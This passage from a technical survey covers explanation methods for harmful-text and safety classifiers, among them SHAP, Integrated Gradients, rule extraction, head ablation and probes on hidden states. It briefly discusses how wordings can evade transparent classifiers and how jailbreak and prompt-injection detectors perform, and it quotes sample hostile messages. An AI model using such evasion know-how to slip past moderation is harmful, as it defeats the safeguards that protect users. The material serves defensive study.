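These rankings describe the forest as a whole and can't explain a particular flag. For that, an engineer can follow the message down each tree. Suppose a forest has only two trees, and each asks whether a message contains a violent verb and whether it contains "you". Tree A asks about the violent verb first and tree B asks about "you" first. Each tree has its own random sample of 100 training messages, with these invented counts:

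| Group of messages | Harmful, tree A | Harmful, tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent verb and "you" | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Violent verb, no "you" | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| "You", no violent verb | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Neither | 9 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

"I could kill for a coffee" belongs in the second row. Tree A scores it 0.55 and tree B scores it 0.65, so the forest scores it 0.60 and flags it at a threshold of 0.5.

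*Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) describes how to divide a random forest's score among the features. At each step down a tree, the share of harmful messages changes, and the method credits the change to the feature used for that split.

| Step | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 0.40 | 0.44 |
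| First question | Violent verb: up to 0.75 (+0.35) | No "you": down to 0.40 (−0.04) |
| Second question | No "you": down to 0.55 (−0.20) | Violent verb: up to 0.65 (+0.25) |

Averaged over the two trees, the starting value is 0.42, the violent verb contributes +0.30 and the absence of "you" contributes −0.12:

0.42 + 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.60.

The violent verb caused the false alarm. The engineer can confirm this by setting the count of violent verbs to zero, which moves the message to the last row of the first table and lowers its score to 0.25.

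The contributions add up exactly to the forest's score because this forest averages the shares from its trees. If the trees voted instead, as they do in Breiman's forests, both would vote "harmful" and the score would be 1, but the contributions would still add up to 0.60. Palczewska and colleagues show that the score and the sum of the contributions agree when every final group contains only one class.

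### TreeSHAP and its baselines

The path method is flawed because a feature's credit depends on the order in which the tree checks features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with two trees that predict the risk of a disease. The first returns 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough and 0 for anyone else, and its average prediction is 20. It checks for fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms, fever gets 20 points of credit and cough gets 40, although they matter equally. The second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough and checks for cough first. Cough now matters more, but its credit for the same patient drops from 40 to 25.

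SHAP values avoid this by averaging a feature's credit over every possible order of introducing the features. Fever and cough then get 30 points each in the first tree, while in the second cough gets 35 and fever gets 30. The choice of method may matter less in a large forest, because different trees split on features in different orders. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues note in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that path contributions converge to SHAP values in an infinite forest of random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features.

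Trying every subset of M features takes a number of steps proportional to 2^M, which is impossible for more than a few dozen features. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to get the exact answer in about

trees × final groups per tree × depth²

steps. In the 2018 paper it explained one prediction from 1,000 XGBoost trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. A text forest can be slower to explain because its trees grow deeper. With 300 trees, 2,750 final groups in each and a depth of 40 (a guess), the formula gives 13 times as many steps, or about one second per message. The forest that Majhi and colleagues timed took 67 ms to score a message, so a busy site would probably compute explanations only for the messages it flags.

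The engineer also has to decide what the forest should do when a feature is "missing" from a subset. Path-dependent TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by how many training messages went each way. The background version, also called interventional, fills in the missing feature with values from a set of reference messages and averages the results. For the coffee message, the methods give:

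| Method | Starting value | Violent verb | No "you" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path contributions | 0.42 | +0.30 | −0.12 | 0.60 |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | 0.42 | +0.28 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| TreeSHAP, background of training messages | 0.42 | +0.27 | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| TreeSHAP, background of messages with neither feature | 0.25 | +0.35 | 0 | 0.60 |

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the path-dependent and background versions differ whenever features are correlated. Here the difference is small because violent verbs and "you" occur together only slightly more often than they would by chance. The choice of reference messages has a larger effect. If the reference messages have neither feature, the coffee message differs from them only in its violent verb, so the verb receives the full attribution.

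*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP is the most widely used because it is efficient. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that give identical outputs for every input and finds that the path-dependent version ranks their features differently. The background version gives both trees the same feature values. Classifiers that make the same decisions should get the same explanations, so an auditor should prefer the background version and name the reference messages in the report.

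The background version needs a large reference set to be precise. Quadrupling the number of reference messages roughly halves the typical error, but with the standard algorithm it also quadruples the computation. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes a faster algorithm that processes the trees and the reference messages in advance. With it, the time to explain 10,000 messages against 1,000 references is proportional to their sum, 11,000, instead of their product, 10 million.

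### Extracting a short list of rules

Another approach replaces the forest with a short list of if-then rules that imitates it. In *RCProb*, Obregon (2026) compared four ways of doing this on 23 general data sets and also trained a single decision tree directly on the data.

| Model | Average number of rules | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | | 0.851 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 36 | 0.834 |
| RCProb | 20 | 0.828 |
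| Single decision tree | 28 | 0.828 |
| inTrees | 15 | 0.778 |
| DefragTrees | 3 | 0.545 |

The best rule lists lost about two points of F1, and the shortest were much worse. The single tree was as accurate as RCProb's rules and took 0.01 seconds to fit, while extracting the rules took 13 seconds. Someone willing to accept a list of 20 or 30 rules may not need a forest. Most of these data sets are unrelated to text. On a collection of spam emails, the closest to harmful text, RuleCOSI+ produced 72 rules and RCProb 47, which is a lot to read. In a separate test on predicting numbers instead of classes, *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that ten rules lost about 10% of the original model's explanatory power (R²) in the median case.

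Extracted rules can also look more certain than they are. Obregon found that 73% of the rules from RuleCOSI+ had a stated probability of exactly 1. For rules that applied to fewer than ten test cases, the stated probability averaged 19 percentage points higher than the rule's accuracy on those cases. RCProb, which Obregon designed to correct this, reduced the gap to 13 points.

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 methods of simplifying a forest and found that none was best for every purpose. inTrees had the best overall results for classification, although the comparison didn't include RuleCOSI+ or RCProb. Like Rudin, the researchers warn that a simplified model can reproduce a forest's predictions while using different features. An auditor who wants to know whether a forest uses a count of religious words should therefore search the forest's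 own splits, which a program can do quickly.

### Repairing the fault, and what the explanation leaves out

The engineer in the coffee example can look up the training messages that have a violent verb and no "you". Suppose the harmful ones threaten a third person ("someone should shoot them") and the harmless ones are idioms ("this heat is killing me"). A better feature would count a violent verb only if a word for someone other than the speaker follows within three words. If this separates the two kinds perfectly, the idioms move to the group with neither feature, and the coffee message scores 0.21 after retraining with the same two questions.

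The new rule will cause new errors. It counts the violent verb in "I'll murder my brother if he ate the last biscuit" but not the one in "shoot the whole lot of them", because "them" is too far after the verb. The engineer therefore has to rerun the classifier on the whole validation set and compare the errors before and after the change.

The explanation helped the engineer find the faulty feature, but it could not show that "could kill for" is an idiom. "Someone should kill the mayor" also has a violent verb and no "you", so this forest gives it the same score (0.60) and the same explanation. The engineer had to read the messages to tell them apart.

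Explanations of missed messages have the same limit. "Nobody wants you here, go back where you came from" scores 0.05, and the path method attributes most of the low score to the absence of a violent verb (−0.34). This describes the calculation accurately but does not show that the message is hostile. Someone who already recognizes the hostility could add a feature for it or have a language model measure it, a design covered later.

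Hand-built features also let an engineer exclude a specific input. If the forest wrongly flags comments that mention gay people, the engineer can delete the count of identity words and retrain, so that the forest no longer uses those words directly. Error rates for each group still need checking, because other features can carry the same bias. Excluding a word is harder with TF-IDF, because deleting the column for "gay" leaves columns for word pairs and runs of characters that contain it.

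The same openness makes the classifier easy to evade, which is the weakness in Rudin's argument noted earlier. For example, "Somebody ought to make sure they never get home" contains neither a violent verb nor "you" and scores 0.25. Keeping the features secret helps only partly, because people can also find the weak points by trying different wordings.

### Models that show more than a forest

A forest is a poor choice for someone who mainly wants a readable model. Logistic regression has one weight per feature, so anyone can check its sums by hand. It is often about as accurate as a forest when both use TF-IDF weights. In the tests by Majhi and colleagues, the two performed equally well on jailbreaks, and the forest's F1 score was 3 points higher on hate speech.

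The regression's main weakness is that it gives each feature the same weight in every message. In the two-tree example, the average score is 0.25 for messages with neither feature, 0.60 with only a violent verb, 0.05 with only "you" and 0.95 with both. Logistic regression adds up its weights in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and in log-odds these scores are −1.1, 0.4, −2.9 and 2.9. A violent verb therefore raises the log-odds by 1.5 in a message without "you" and by 5.9 in a message with it. No single weight fits both cases, so the engineer has to add a third feature for messages that contain both a violent verb and "you".

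A poorly fitting linear model can also give a misleading explanation. In the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, the logistic regression started giving weight to irrelevant features. They argue that boosted trees can be more interpretable than a linear model even when the two are equally accurate. Their test used medical data, but a moderation team could have the same problem if a few capital letters meant nothing but a message entirely in capitals were a strong sign of abuse.

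A single small tree handles combinations such as "violent verb and 'you'" without extra features, and a moderator can follow its whole path to a decision. It is usually less accurate, by about 2 points of F1 in Obregon's tests and 3 to 4 in the 38-model comparison by Abusaqer and colleagues. Single trees are also unstable, so a team that retrains every month may have to explain different rules each time.

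An explainable boosting machine is a compromise between the two. It trains many small trees that each use at most two features, then adds up their outputs. All the trees that use only the share of capitals combine into one curve, which can be flat at first and then rise steeply. Trees that use both violent verbs and "you" combine into one small table. A model with 30 hand-built features then consists of 30 curves and however many pair tables the engineer allows, and people can inspect all of them. Zhang and colleagues' warning about correlated features applies to these curves, which show how the model computes its scores but not necessarily what makes messages harmful.

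None of the harmful-text comparisons in the earlier sections included an explainable boosting machine, so its accuracy on this task is an open question. A team that has already built its features can test this with little extra work by training an explainable boosting machine, a logistic regression, a small tree and a forest on those features, with equal tuning. The forest is worth keeping only if it beats the most readable of the other three by more than the margin the team set in advance.

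## What can be learned about a transformer's decisions

A fine-tuned RoBERTa has 125 million weights and no named features, so an engineer can't trace a flag through it as they could through a forest with hand-built features. Software can still estimate how much each word contributed to a score, and researchers can switch off parts of the model to see which ones its decisions depend on. These methods help engineers look for faults, but they are less useful for explaining why the model flagged a particular text, partly because two equally accurate copies of the same model often produce quite different explanations.

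### Integrated Gradients

RoBERTa-base represents each token as 768 numbers, and software can compute the score's gradient (its sensitivity to a small change) for all of them at once. These gradients are misleading when the score has levelled off. If a message contains several clear insults, slightly weakening one barely changes the score, so each insult has a gradient close to zero even though together they caused the flag.

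Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided this problem with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients over a series of inputs. The series starts from a baseline that stands for an empty message, usually a vector of zeros for each token, and moves in small equal steps to the real message. For input number i, the contribution is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

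where F is the model's score, x the message, x′ the baseline, and α how far along the way the input is. The integral is the average gradient. Adding up the results for a token's 768 numbers gives that token's contribution.

As an illustration with invented scores, take "Nobody wants you here, go back where you came from" and treat its two halves as single inputs. Suppose the model gives 0.05 to the baseline, 0.55 to the first half alone, 0.80 to the second half alone and 0.90 to the whole message. If a and b are the strengths of the two halves, from 0 to 1, a formula that fits these scores is

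F = 0.05 + 0.50a + 0.75b − 0.40ab.

The last term is negative because each half adds less when the other is already there. Two steps are enough for such a simple formula:

| Strength of the message | Gradient, "Nobody wants you here" | Gradient, "go back where you came from" |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The contributions are 0.30 and 0.55, which add up to 0.85, the message's score minus the baseline's. Contributions add up to this difference for any network whose score changes smoothly enough. The gradients at the full message are only 0.10 and 0.35, which total 0.45, about half of the difference.

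For a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total. Checking the sum shows whether there were enough steps, but not whether the baseline was sensible. A baseline of zero vectors doesn't correspond to any real message, but the researchers argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. Since another baseline could change the contributions, anyone publishing an explanation should name the baseline and its score.

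They also proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single path from baseline to message and always gives equal credit to inputs with the same role. Later proofs also identify Integrated Gradients as the unique method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that each one fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The proofs are a good reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to raw gradients, but they don't guarantee that its output will make sense to a moderator.

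### SHAP over tokens

For a transformer, the features in a SHAP calculation are tokens. In the example, "Nobody wants you here" adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.30. The other half gets 0.55. These values match the Integrated Gradients results because the invented formula is simple, but the two methods can disagree on other functions. If a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while SHAP splits the credit equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

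Trying every subset would take 1,024 scores for ten tokens and over a quadrillion for fifty, and TreeSHAP's shortcut works only for trees. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed Kernel SHAP, which scores a sample of subsets and fits a linear regression to the results. With M tokens, of which s remain, each subset has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

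where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For ten tokens, a subset with one or nine of them weighs 70 times as much as a subset with five. LIME fits a similar regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb, so its values needn't add up to the score.

The main weakness of SHAP on text is how it handles missing tokens. Lundberg and Lee define the score for an input with a missing feature as the model's average score over plausible replacements. In practice, the software usually replaces the token with a marker, whatever the surrounding words are. The model therefore scores many broken sentences, which is also a problem in comprehensiveness tests.

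Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both inexpensive if a site explains only flagged messages. At the cloud prices given earlier, DeBERTa scores a million messages for $7.68. Computing a gradient takes about as much computation as scoring a message twice, so Integrated Gradients with 50 steps would cost about 0.08 cents per message. SHAP would cost about 1.2 cents per message with 1,500 altered copies, the number that Islam and Surdeanu used for LIME. Batching would reduce both costs. By comparison, a 30-second review by someone earning $20 an hour costs about 17 cents.

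### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

A transformer already computes attention weights, so displaying them as a heat map over the message takes almost no extra compute. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that such maps are misleading. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also often found very different attention weights that gave the same prediction.

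Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had imposed those alternative weights on a finished model, one text at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to use different weights, then tested how well each set of weights guided a simpler network. On film reviews, the simpler network reached an F1 of 0.91 with the original weights and 0.70 with the alternatives, so the original weights carried information about which words mattered. On a medical task, the alternatives did as well as the originals. They concluded that attention can provide one of several possible explanations.

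Both experiments used LSTMs, an older type of network, with a single attention layer. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights. After the first layer, the vector at "back" already includes information from other words, so a large weight on it doesn't mean that the word "back" itself was important. Anyone who shows attention weights to users should first test them by removing the text with the highest weights, as *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does with sentences.

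### SHAP and Integrated Gradients on Civil Comments

Dhara and Sheth applied both methods to the RoBERTa model whose errors are counted in the first section. SHAP attributed most of the prediction to a few explicit words, such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spread the attribution over more of the comment. A moderator would learn little from the explanation for one harmless comment, which the model classified with 99.7% confidence. The largest contributions came from "away", "war" and "to", and "http" was also among the top eight.

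In the model's false alarms, the credit tended to fall on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term. One false alarm was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton and the "deplorable masses". In the misses, the contributions were weak and scattered, partly because contributions must add up to the score minus the baseline's score. A missed comment has a low score, so its contributions are small unless large positive and negative values cancel out.

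Dhara and Sheth suggest that Integrated Gradients captures context better than SHAP, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They compared selected cases by eye and ran no faithfulness test. Their SHAP plots show two comments that the model flagged, while their token values for Integrated Gradients come from one it did not flag. Scattered contributions might reflect either context or noise.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran a removal test. They replaced the tokens in a message one at a time, starting with those each method ranked most important, until the model changed its prediction. For a RoBERTa trained on film-review sentences, this required replacing 25% of the tokens in SHAP's order, 48% in Integrated Gradients' order and 67% in random order. SHAP was better than Integrated Gradients at finding decisive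 words, though the test favours SHAP because it also works by replacing tokens.

The pattern in the false alarms is still a useful lead. An engineer who suspects that a political term triggers them can insert the term into a few hundred harmless comments and count how many the model newly flags. This tests the model directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether the SHAP values were accurate.

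### Explanations that change between training runs

Zafar and colleagues also fine-tuned each of their models twice, changing only the random starting weights of the classification head. The two versions made nearly the same predictions. The researchers then compared the top-ranked quarter of tokens in each explanation. For RoBERTa, the table shows the number of tokens on both lists as a share of those on either list.

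| Task | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 35% | 55% |
| Film-review sentences | 37% | 65% |
| Film reviews | 36% | 50% |
| Biographies | 51% | 71% |

Two random lists would score about 14%. A score of 36% means that the lists have only about half their tokens in common.

In a second test, Zafar and colleagues compared a trained model with a copy whose classification head had random weights. Averaged over four models and four tasks, the overlap for Integrated Gradients was 50%, only slightly lower than the 56% between two trained models. For SHAP, the figures were 29% and 65%. Some overlap is natural because the copy kept the rest of the trained model, but the Integrated Gradients rankings seem to have depended very little on what the head had learned. This may be partly because the researchers ranked tokens by the size of their contributions, regardless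 of whether they raised or lowered the score.

*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert et al., 2024) later found the same instability with many more training runs. The study fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, 200 times to separate news from opinion articles. It then selected 100 models with accuracies between 95.0% and 95.7%, too close to distinguish on its 1,000 test articles. On two short passages that the models classified the same way, the correlation between their explanations was only 0.13 and 0.38. A logistic regression on 19 hand-built features gave the same explanation every time because its training has only one solution. A random forest lacks this stability because its trees depend on the random seed. The regression explained 1,000 articles in 4 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for CamemBERT, but it was only 88.9% accurate,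 and its weights would still change with new training data.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied what makes explanations stable. They trained 200 models per task and measured how well each model's explanation correlated with the average of the others. Explanations were almost identical across models when one class always contained the name "John" and the other always contained "James". When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7. Explanations were also more stable for sorting physics and mathematics abstracts, which have distinctive vocabularies, than for separating news from opinion.

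The pattern is probably similar for harmful text. Explanations should be fairly stable for a comment with an obvious slur and less stable for one like "go back where you came from". They may be least stable for harmless verdicts, because harmless messages mostly share the absence of harmful content, and these methods can attribute a verdict only to words that are present.

Explanations that vary between training runs can still be faithful, because two models can classify a message the same way for different reasons. But some of the variation may come from the method Bogaert, Loncour and their colleagues used, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the layers and divides it among the tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that this method can give different explanations for two networks that always produce the same scores. Whatever the cause, an explanation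 from one training run is weak evidence of how the next version will behave. A team that retrains every month should repeat its checks each time, and an engineer looking for faults can train five versions and concentrate on the words that rank highly in most of them.

### Training a classifier to mark words

Islam and Surdeanu built the explanation into the classifier. Their guardrail for chatbot prompts has a DeBERTa encoder shared by two heads. One head classifies the whole prompt as safe or unsafe, and the other does the same for each word. In "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", the second head should label "hack" and "steal personal data" as unsafe.

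To get training labels, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini two leading questions, why each prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. They used the answers only if the model rejected the false premise, and kept only the words it listed both times. This produced word labels for between 66% and 86% of the prompts in their three collections. They trained the guardrail on the rest using only the verdict.

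On AEGIS2.0, one of the three collections, the marks made by the guardrail's large version matched GPT-4o-mini's with an F1 of 0.80. SHAP and LIME, applied to an ordinary classifier, scored 0.46 and 0.32. This comparison measures plausibility and favours the guardrail, which was trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels. Those labels are also imperfect. One person marked 50 prompts from each collection and agreed with them only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.55), mostly because the person marked longer phrases.

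For faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that the guardrail had marked most confidently, and measured the F1 of its verdicts again. These are the results for the large version:

| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The marked words clearly affect the verdict, especially on AEGIS2.0. On WildGuardMix, the guardrail still flags most unsafe prompts when its three top words are masked, so the marks leave out much of what it relies on there. The test also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen words. Masking "hack" and "steal" makes a prompt less harmful, so any good classifier should flag it less often. The verdict and the marks come from separate heads, and neither head uses the other's output, so the design doesn't force the verdict to depend on the marks.

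Marking words adds almost no computing time. The base version takes 8.3 milliseconds per prompt on an H100 GPU to produce both the verdict and the marks, and the large version takes 14.6. Learning to mark words made little difference to the verdicts on AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix. On ToxicChat, the base version's F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.77 for the same model trained on verdicts alone, but setting its threshold on validation data raised its F1 to 0.75. This is a good option for a team that wants quick highlights for moderators, provided that the team tests the highlights against random words.

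### Recovering a short rule from the model

Another approach explains a classifier with a rule that reproduces its verdicts, rather than with a list of words. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from language models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights, fine-tuned as classifiers. It converts the hidden vectors in a model's later layers into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary, records which words score highest anywhere in each message, and selects the 16 words that best separate the classifier's positive verdicts from its negative ones. The rule is a logistic regression on 16 yes-or-no variables, each showing whether one of these words was recorded for the message.

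A variable such as "hate" can be active without the word appearing in the text. In one toxic message, it was active at "dark" and "shameless". On average, only about 10% of activations came from the variable's own word appearing in the text. The next table shows how often different rules agreed with the smallest classifier on new messages.

| Rule | Average of six two-class tasks | Toxicity | Hate speech, three classes |
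|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest verdict | 53.7% | 57.2% | 47.7% |
| 16 words from the text | 71.7% | 61.0% | 65.3% |
| 16 internal variables | 88.8% | 90.5% | 66.0% |

The toxicity result is impressive for a rule that fits on one page. But on the hate-speech task, internal variables were hardly better than ordinary words, and the rule disagreed with the classifier on a third of messages.

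Agreement was also lower on the classifiers' errors, where an engineer would most need it. Across the six two-class tasks, the classifiers made 281 errors on the test messages, and the rules reproduced 66% of them.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the rules point to words that affect the classifier. They deleted the words where the most influential variable was active and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction. It did so 12 percentage points more often than after random deletions of the same length. In one message, deleting "dark" and "shameless" changed the verdict from toxic to harmless, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement alone. However, the variables' names are only approximate, since an active "hate" means that a hidden vector resembled that word, which doesn't show that the model detected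 hatred.

Computing the variables means comparing vectors from up to ten layers with the whole vocabulary, which probably takes more computation than producing the verdict. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues trained a small model with 33 million weights to predict the 16 variables from the text, and left the rule unchanged. Its verdicts agreed with the original classifier's 91% of the time, and 93% when its training also rewarded matching the verdicts. But it got all 16 variables right on fewer than a fifth of messages, and the extra reward made its variables less accurate overall. The small model therefore takes little computation and imitates the classifier's verdicts well, but it is an unreliable account of how the classifier reached them. These results may not carry over to RoBERTa, because all the classifiers in the study were generative language models.

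### Switching off attention heads

Researchers can also disable parts of a model to see how its performance changes. Furniturewala and Zubiaga set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and measured how much worse the classifier became. They did this for all 144 heads in BERT and RoBERTa, after training each model on a collection of human-written comments they call Jigsaw and on ToxiGen, which contains subtler statements about minority groups that GPT-3 generated.

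| Model and collection | Accuracy, all heads | Loss without the most important head |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.4% | 5.0 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.9% | 11.6 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.4% | 0.6 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.0% | 0.5 points |

On Jigsaw, RoBERTa relied heavily on one attention head in its sixth layer, while on ToxiGen, where the hostility is indirect, it relied on many heads. Examining individual heads is therefore least informative for indirect hostility, which is also the hardest kind to classify.

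The result is faithful in that removing the head changes the model's decisions, but it doesn't show which words the head responds to or what it computes from them. A head can also be important even if removing it causes only a small loss, because other heads may perform the same function. The full analysis needs 1.44 million scores for 10,000 messages, which costs about $11 at DeBERTa's price, and a team has to run it only once per model. Analyzing a single misclassified message takes 144 scores and costs about 0.1 cents.

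Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest switching off the most exploitable heads to protect classifiers from disguised messages. This lowered accuracy by no more than 0.6 points on Jigsaw's natural mixture, where 7.9% of comments are toxic. However, RoBERTa kept its accuracy there mainly by flagging very few comments, so it missed many more of the toxic ones. Without two of its heads, it lost 1.7 points of accuracy when 10% of the comments were toxic and 36.9 points when 90% were. Together with its accuracy on the balanced and natural test sets, these losses imply that its recall fell from about 63% to 21% and its false-positive rate from about 3% to almost zero.

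## Designs that combine the two

A simple classifier and a language model can work together in two ways. In the first, the language model turns each message into features, from which the simple classifier calculates a score. This can improve accuracy a lot, but it saves computation only if the language model has to run anyway. In the second, the simple classifier scores every message and passes only the uncertain ones to the language model. This saves computation, but it can't correct errors that the simple classifier makes with high confidence.

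### Linear classifiers on hidden states

Hidden states, which the first section called frozen embeddings, are the vectors inside a language model's layers. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) removed all the layers after a chosen one from a small language model and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting hidden state. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose hidden states have 896 numbers, the classifier has 897 weights, one per number plus a constant. The table gives weighted F1 on about 1,700 test messages per task.

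| Classifier | Unsafe content | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made safety model | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Linear classifier, layer 12 of 24 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Linear classifier, layer 24 of 24 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The linear classifier overtook GPT-4o after 15 training examples on unsafe content and 55 on prompt injection (attempts to make a chatbot depart from its operator's instructions). But the models it was compared with had no training on these data sets, so it had the advantage over ready-made models described earlier. Sawtell and colleagues also took all the unsafe messages from one collection and all the safe ones from another, so a classifier could score well by recognising the collection, and 15 examples may be enough to learn that difference. The prompt-injection messages all came from one collection, which makes that result more convincing.

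Hidden states did less well in other tests. Majhi and colleagues fitted an SVM to the frozen hidden states of Mamba, and it misclassified 270 of the 5,924 familiar jailbreak prompts, while LightGBM on word weights misclassified 199. Frozen BERT vectors also did worse than word weights in the tests described earlier, though larger language models produce better vectors.

The classifier's 897 weights explain almost nothing, because the coordinates they apply to have no human-readable labels. Sawtell and colleagues suggest explaining the classifier with SHAP values, but these would only show how much each coordinate changed the score, for example that coordinate 412 raised it by 0.03.

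The compute needed depends on whether the language model is already running. Each layer of Qwen 2.5 0.5B has about 15 million weights, so 12 layers need about 180 million multiplications per token, twice as many as RoBERTa-base. Five layers need about 75 million, slightly fewer than RoBERTa, and matched the full model's 0.95 on unsafe content. A standalone classifier of this kind therefore saves little or no compute compared with RoBERTa. But if a chatbot company runs the classifier on its own chatbot's hidden states, those are already computed, and a score takes only 896 more multiplications. The company has to refit the classifier whenever it changes the chatbot model, because the hidden states' coordinates change too.

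Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, score tokens without fitted weights. They take about 50 words that stand for a concept and record, for each word, whether each coordinate of the hidden state is positive or negative. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of the concept's words and 30% of all other words scores (1 + 0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.8. They keep coordinates that score at least 0.75. A new token's score is the share of the kept coordinates that have the expected sign.

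For everyday concepts such as animals and emotions, the method separated a concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary with an AUC above 0.99, and from other words in running text with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.96. Nalagatla and colleagues propose using it to screen prompts before a chatbot answers. Recognising a harmful request is harder than recognising words about weapons, because a history question can contain the same words. A person can check the calculation by hand, but the individual coordinates still have no names.

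### Rules built from sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. It is trained to reconstruct the original vector from those features, each of which is meant to respond to a narrower kind of text than the hidden state's unnamed coordinates do. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven models. Those for Qwen3-1.7B have about 32,000 features per layer, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at any token.

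The team then built a toxicity classifier without training any further weights. They scored each feature by the share of 2,000 toxic messages in which it was active at any token, minus the same share for 2,000 clean messages. A feature active in 70% of toxic messages and 5% of clean ones would score 0.65. They kept the highest-scoring features, up to ten, and flagged a message if any of them was active at any token.

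On 1,000 English messages, half of them toxic, the best layer gave an F1 above 0.90. One or two features did nearly as well as ten, probably because the rule flags a message when any feature is active, so each extra feature can add false alarms as well as correct detections. If ten features were each independently active in 1% of clean messages, the rule would flag 9.6% of them. About 400 labelled messages were enough for 99% of the full performance. Features chosen on English also worked well on Russian and French, but much less well on Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

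A rule that caught 90% of toxic messages and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones would have a precision of 90% on this balanced test, but only 44% on a site where 8% of comments are toxic. The toxicity experiments in *Qwen-Scope* don't include a trained classifier, so they can't show how much less accurate the simple rule is than one.

An engineer can trace every flag to a feature, a layer and a token. But knowing that feature 6,159 was active at the fourth word is useful only if someone knows what the feature responds to, which the method deliberately does not determine. A feature that responds to insults and one that responds to any mention of a minority could both score highly on biased training data. To tell them apart, the engineer can read the messages in which each feature is most active, or have a language model describe what those messages share, though the description may be wrong.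 Nalagatla and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders found similarly clean-looking features in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing.

The rule needs more compute than a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Qwen3-1.7B has to process the message up to a middle or late layer, and the autoencoder then compares each token's 2,048 numbers with all 32,000 features to find the most active ones. That comparison takes about 67 million multiplications per token, nearly as many as all of RoBERTa-base, and about 270 million with Qwen3-8B. As with hidden states, the method makes most sense for a company that already runs the language model and trains or downloads the autoencoder for other purposes.

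### Named concepts scored by a language model

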